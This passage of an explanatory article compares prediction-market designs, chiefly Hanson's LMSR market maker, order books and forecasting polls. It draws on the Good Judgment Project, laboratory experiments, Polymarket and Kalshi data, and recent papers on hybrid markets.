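The markets had 404 ordinary and 122 elite forecasters, and the polls had 430 and 139. With the full formula, the polls scored 0.015 better than the markets overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using elite forecasters improved the score by 0.045, about three times as much. However, the project did not assign the elite forecasters at random, since many chose their own system and most of the others stayed with the kind they had used before.

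The full formula favored recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and moved the combined forecast farther from 50%. The project could use data from three earlier seasons to choose these settings. The most accurate person in the ordinary polls received about 16 times the weight of a typical participant. An organization just starting to forecast has no such records and might have to use a plain average. That average did slightly worse than the LMSR among ordinary forecasters and slightly better among elite ones.

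The LMSR's prices were also too cautious. Atanasov and colleagues corrected them by multiplying their log-odds by 1.32, which turns a forecast of 80% into 86.2%. This improved the elite market's score from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the elite polls' 0.156. They had found that the same multiplier worked best on the previous season's LMSR prices, so they could have applied it without knowing the answers.

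Part of this caution may come from the market maker, which affects the price like an extra trader who always believes the opening forecast. By the earlier formula, multiplying the log-odds by 1.32 would cancel this bias if b were 32% of the traders' combined risk tolerance. But the polls needed a similar correction and had no market maker, so the market maker can't be the whole explanation.

An earlier study of the project had found that team polls beat markets, but those markets used order books. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* cites the same study as evidence for markets, because the markets were more accurate on 261 events than the plain average of a poll. Whether markets beat polls therefore depends on the kind of market and on how well the poll's answers are combined. Atanasov and colleagues advise against order books when a question has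 about five ordinary forecasters or fewer.

### Small groups and many outcomes

Laboratory experiments can test much smaller groups, and they let researchers calculate the forecast that someone with everybody's information would make. In *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009) had three people forecast three related yes-or-no variables, which have eight joint states, and six people forecast eight variables, which have 256 joint states.

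A full forecast in the larger setting consists of 255 independent probabilities, or more than 40 per person. Separate markets on the eight variables produce only eight prices. The experiment compared such markets with:

- a combinatorial call market, which collects orders and matches them all at once;
- a combinatorial market maker based on Hanson's scoring rule;
- people working alone and paid by a scoring rule;
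- two ways of pooling those individual reports.

The experiments measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the market maker was among the most accurate methods in both settings. In the larger setting, pooled individual reports did about as well, and both did better than the separate markets and the call market. The result supports Hanson's claim that a few people can produce a joint forecast through a market maker, but it gives no clear reason to prefer the market maker to a good method of pooling individual reports. Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* also covers these experiments.

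Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, tested Hanson's rule in groups of three against an order book, a betting pool like those at racetracks, and an iterated poll, in which people report their forecasts, see the group's average and then revise. According to the published article, *Prediction Markets* (2010), the poll beat the order book when the information was complex. Because people in an iterated poll can learn from one another, unlike the isolated forecasters in the 2009 experiment, the poll is a stronger competitor for the LMSR than a simple pool of forecasts.

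In the Gates Hillman market, described in *Automated Market-Making in the Large* (2010), Othman and Sandholm tried the LMSR on a question with far more outcomes. People at Carnegie Mellon University bet on which of 365 days the university's new computer science buildings would open. Over almost a year, 169 active traders placed nearly 40,000 bets. With an order book, traders would have had to agree on dates as well as prices, but the market maker could accept a bet on any range of days.

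The market also had a problem that Othman and Sandholm called spikiness, in which single days had much higher prices than the days around them. The LMSR's formula explains why. If b is $100 and all 365 days start at 0.27%, spending $20 on a single day raises its price to 18.4% and lowers the price of every other day to 0.22%. These prices imply that this day is about 80 times as likely as the day before or after, which hardly anyone would believe about a building. Spending the same $20 on a whole week would raise each of its days to only 2.8%.

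Othman and Sandholm also complained that the market didn't deepen as people traded more, which led to the liquidity-sensitive design they helped develop that year. They had no order book or poll to compare with the Gates Hillman market, so it shows how people use an LMSR but not whether it forecast better than the alternatives.

Slamka, Skiera and Spann (2013) compared four automated market makers in simulations. The LMSR was one of the two most accurate and cost the operator relatively little, but it performed less well when trading was noisy.

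### Why the largest platforms use order books

Trading on prediction markets reached $2.8 billion a week in late 2024, according to *Who Aggregates Information?*, and most of it took place on order books. Polymarket, a blockchain-based platform, opened in 2020 with an automated market maker and switched to an order book in 2022. Kalshi also uses an order book.

These exchanges can create shares without risking their own money, because a buyer of Yes and a buyer of No together pay the $1 for a complete set. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (Feil and Nendel, 2026) explains that such an exchange records every offer to buy Yes as an offer to sell No. The two sides therefore share one set of prices.

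Feil and Nendel emphasize that order-book prices can change without a trade. When news breaks, people withdraw their old offers and post new ones. An LMSR changes its price only when somebody trades, so the first person to act on public news profits at the operator's expense. With b at $100, if news raises the chance of an event from 50% to 70%, that person can expect to make $8.23 by moving the price to match.

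This becomes expensive in a large market. For a $100,000 purchase to raise a 50% price by only one percentage point, b must be about $4.95 million. The operator could then lose up to $3.43 million, and the same piece of news would be worth about $407,000 to whoever traded on it first.

The largest platforms could afford the market maker's worst-case loss. Feil and Nendel put trading in Polymarket's market on the winner of the 2024 US presidential election at about $3.7 billion, so a 0.1% fee would have covered that loss. But a platform has little reason to pay for depth when people will provide it in the hope of making a profit, as they do on Kalshi.

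An order book relies on traders to post offers, and few people will do so in a thin market. In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, a typical question lasted 82 days and received about four orders a day. The market maker's subsidy is most useful in such a market because it pays for a trading partner that would otherwise be missing.

Hanson expected a market scoring rule to be as accurate as an ordinary market when there were many traders and more accurate when there were few. The tournament's results are broadly consistent with this. But if the two are equally accurate in a busy market, a platform has no reason to choose the scoring rule there, because it needs a subsidy.

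### An order book and an LMSR side by side

A platform can run an order book and an LMSR at the same time on the same question. *Who Aggregates Information?*, a September 2026 paper, models this arrangement. Two of its three authors work at Gensyn, whose Delphi platform uses an LMSR.

The model begins with an observation about who pays market makers, the people who make offers in an order book. In a sample of 738,393 trades from one day of Polymarket's five-minute bets on the price of Bitcoin, regular market makers finished $45,300 ahead, while ordinary traders lost $66,700. The market makers profited mostly by holding shares in whichever side other people had undervalued. They earned 91.4% of their profit when the bets settled, and less than 9% from buying at one price and selling at another before settlement.

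In the model, a yes-or-no market opens at 50% and proceeds as follows:

1. The LMSR's provider chooses b.
2. Market makers see b, then post offers to buy and sell in the order book. They can't change these offers later.
3. News raises or lowers the chance of Yes by a known amount. Informed traders see the news and trade first.
4. Uninformed traders arrive. They accept the new price as a starting point, but some of them will pay too much for one side.
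5. The market settles.

Suppose the news will move the chance of Yes to either 60% or 40%. A market maker who offers to sell Yes at 55 cents loses 5 cents a share to informed buyers if the news is good. If the news is bad, they buy No instead. The market maker therefore has to ask at least 60 cents for Yes and bid at most 40. Informed traders can't profit from the order book at those prices, so they all trade with the LMSR instead.

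The LMSR loses money to informed traders, and its price comes to reflect their news. An order book depends on uninformed traders who overpay. The LMSR can also recover some of its loss from uninformed traders, because their purchases push its price past the true probability.

The provider's best choice of b balances these effects. Suppose good news has raised the true chance to 60% and the order book is asking 70 cents. Uninformed buyers want a total of 44.18 Yes shares and will pay at least 70 cents for each, but they buy from the LMSR while it is cheaper. Leaving out fees, the average results are:

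| b | LMSR's loss to informed traders | LMSR's gain from uninformed traders | LMSR's overall profit | Shares left for the order book to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1.01 | $1.13 | $0.12 | 22.09 |
| $100 | $2.01 | $2.26 | $0.24 | 0 |
| $200 | $4.03 | $1.15 | −$2.88 | 0 |

Doubling b doubles the loss to informed traders. The gain from uninformed buyers eventually falls as b grows, because they no longer push the price far enough to overpay by much. In this example the best b is $100. The full model includes fees, buyers with different price limits and people who overpay for the less likely side, but its optimal b depends on the same trade-off. The model also assumes that uninformed demand is strong enough to make some positive b profitable.

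How b affects the order book depends on how people choose where to trade. If everyone willing to trade at the order book's price trades there, b doesn't affect that price. If they buy the LMSR's cheaper shares first, a larger b leaves the order book with fewer customers.

When an LMSR operates alongside an order book, it takes some customers from the market makers who post offers there. If those market makers compete with one another, they have to widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, because fewer customers have to cover the same cost of posting offers. If there is only one such market maker, it does better by narrowing the gap. The higher it sets its selling price, the more shares the LMSR can sell before reaching that price, and a larger b increases this number further. If b is large enough, nobody finds it worthwhile to post offers.

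The model predicts that market makers will hold shares on both sides when little news is likely and on only one side when a large change is possible. It also predicts that a deeper LMSR will change the order book's prices in one of the two ways just described. Neither Polymarket sample includes an LMSR, so the data can't be used to test where people would trade if they had both an LMSR and an order book.

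A bigger weakness of the model is that market makers can't revise their offers after the news. Feil and Nendel identify the ability to do so as a basic difference between order books and automated market makers, so the model removes one of the order book's main advantages before comparing the two. The paper acknowledges that letting market makers update their offers is an important open question.

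### Questions with several outcomes

*Who Aggregates Information?* makes a stronger claim about questions with three or more outcomes, which exchanges often split into separate yes-or-no markets. Suppose people only switch between outcomes, for instance by selling candidate B and buying candidate A. The cost of switching depends on the difference between the two prices, so market makers could raise every price by 5 cents without affecting any trade. The trades would then show how the candidates compare but not how likely any one of them is to win.

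This conclusion depends on people trading only in pairs. On real exchanges, they can buy shares in only one candidate, and a 5-cent increase matters to them. Others can profit if the total price of a complete set moves too far from $1. In 16,036 Polymarket events, the midpoints between buying and selling prices added up to about $1 when averaged over each market's life, but they drifted above $1 when the researchers compared markets of the same age.

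Actually buying a complete set cost more, and the cost rose with the number of outcomes. A set with ten outcomes cost about 10 cents more than a set with two. Nearly all of this increase came from the gap between buying and selling prices in each separate market. The increase disappeared when the researchers counted only prices from trades of at least 100 shares, so it seems to reflect small offers at poor prices. An LMSR without fees always sells a complete set for exactly $1.

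An LMSR also needs less money in reserve than separate markets for each outcome, as does any system that treats the question as a whole. If an exchange runs ten separate markets and each needs $100 to cover its possible losses, the total is $1,000. One LMSR with b at $100 and ten equally likely outcomes needs $230.26. The exchange could reduce its own requirement by taking into account that only one of the ten outcomes can happen.

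### Hybrid markets

An operator can combine limit orders and a market maker in one market with a single price, using the method Hanson sketched in 2003.

Heidari and colleagues expect the market maker to handle most of the early trades and a smaller proportion as more people arrive. Suppose b is $100, the price is 50%, and other traders have offered to sell 10,000 Yes shares at 60 cents. Someone who buys 10,000 shares gets 40.55 from the LMSR and the other 9,959.45 from those traders. The LMSR supplies only 0.4% of the order, but it loses $18.23 if the answer is Yes, the same as if it had raised the price from 50% to 60% without the other traders' offers.

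A hybrid can therefore start as a subsidized market and come to work much like an order book without a change of rules. But the market maker still doesn't adjust to public news until someone trades with it, so fast traders continue to profit from it. The operator loses little to them when b is small, and may no longer need a large b once the market is busy.

Hybrids are harder to run when people bet on combinations. Heidari and colleagues simulated a market on the 32 possible results of the 2008 US presidential election in five states. They turned 1,000 real forecasts into orders for 10 shares each and compared their algorithm with a simple method that fills a small part of each order in turn.

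When both methods used steps of the same size, the algorithm produced more trading and was better at filling waiting orders once the price became acceptable. But it was too slow to use very small steps. With very small steps, the simple method gave traders the largest total gain of any version tested, with few violations of their price limits. The simple method may therefore be good enough for an operator.

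These simulations measured how well the methods filled orders, not how accurately the prices forecast the results. The simulated traders didn't react to one another or choose when to trade. *Who Aggregates Information?* notes that hybrid designs have existed for years without reaching a large scale.

### What platform records cannot settle

Polymarket's growth after it adopted an order book does not show that order books are better than the LMSR, because its earlier market maker used a constant-product rule. The platform also had to keep out American traders after a settlement with a US regulator in 2022, the year it changed its mechanism, and a presidential election brought in many new users in 2024.

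Kalshi's history has a similar problem. A legal dispute kept it from offering a 2024 presidential market until October, and trading in that market then exceeded $500 million. Trading rose suddenly after a change in what people could bet on, and Kalshi used an order book both before and after.

Fees and other terms also differ. In the sample of Bitcoin bets, Polymarket charged 1.8% to people who accepted an offer and nothing to those who posted one. In July 2026 it was paying 3.25% a year on some long-term positions, including bets on the 2028 presidential election. Such payments make people more willing to hold shares for years, which can improve long-term forecasts with either an order book or an automated market maker.

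The popularity of a mechanism is also a poor measure of its accuracy. Platforms earn money from trading, and people may trade more on a football match than on a question whose answer would help a government or a company. Randomly assigning similar questions to an order book or an LMSR, with the same fees and rules, would isolate the effect of the mechanism. The Good Judgment Project came close by randomly assigning people, but it used play money, and the large real-money platforms have not published a comparable test.
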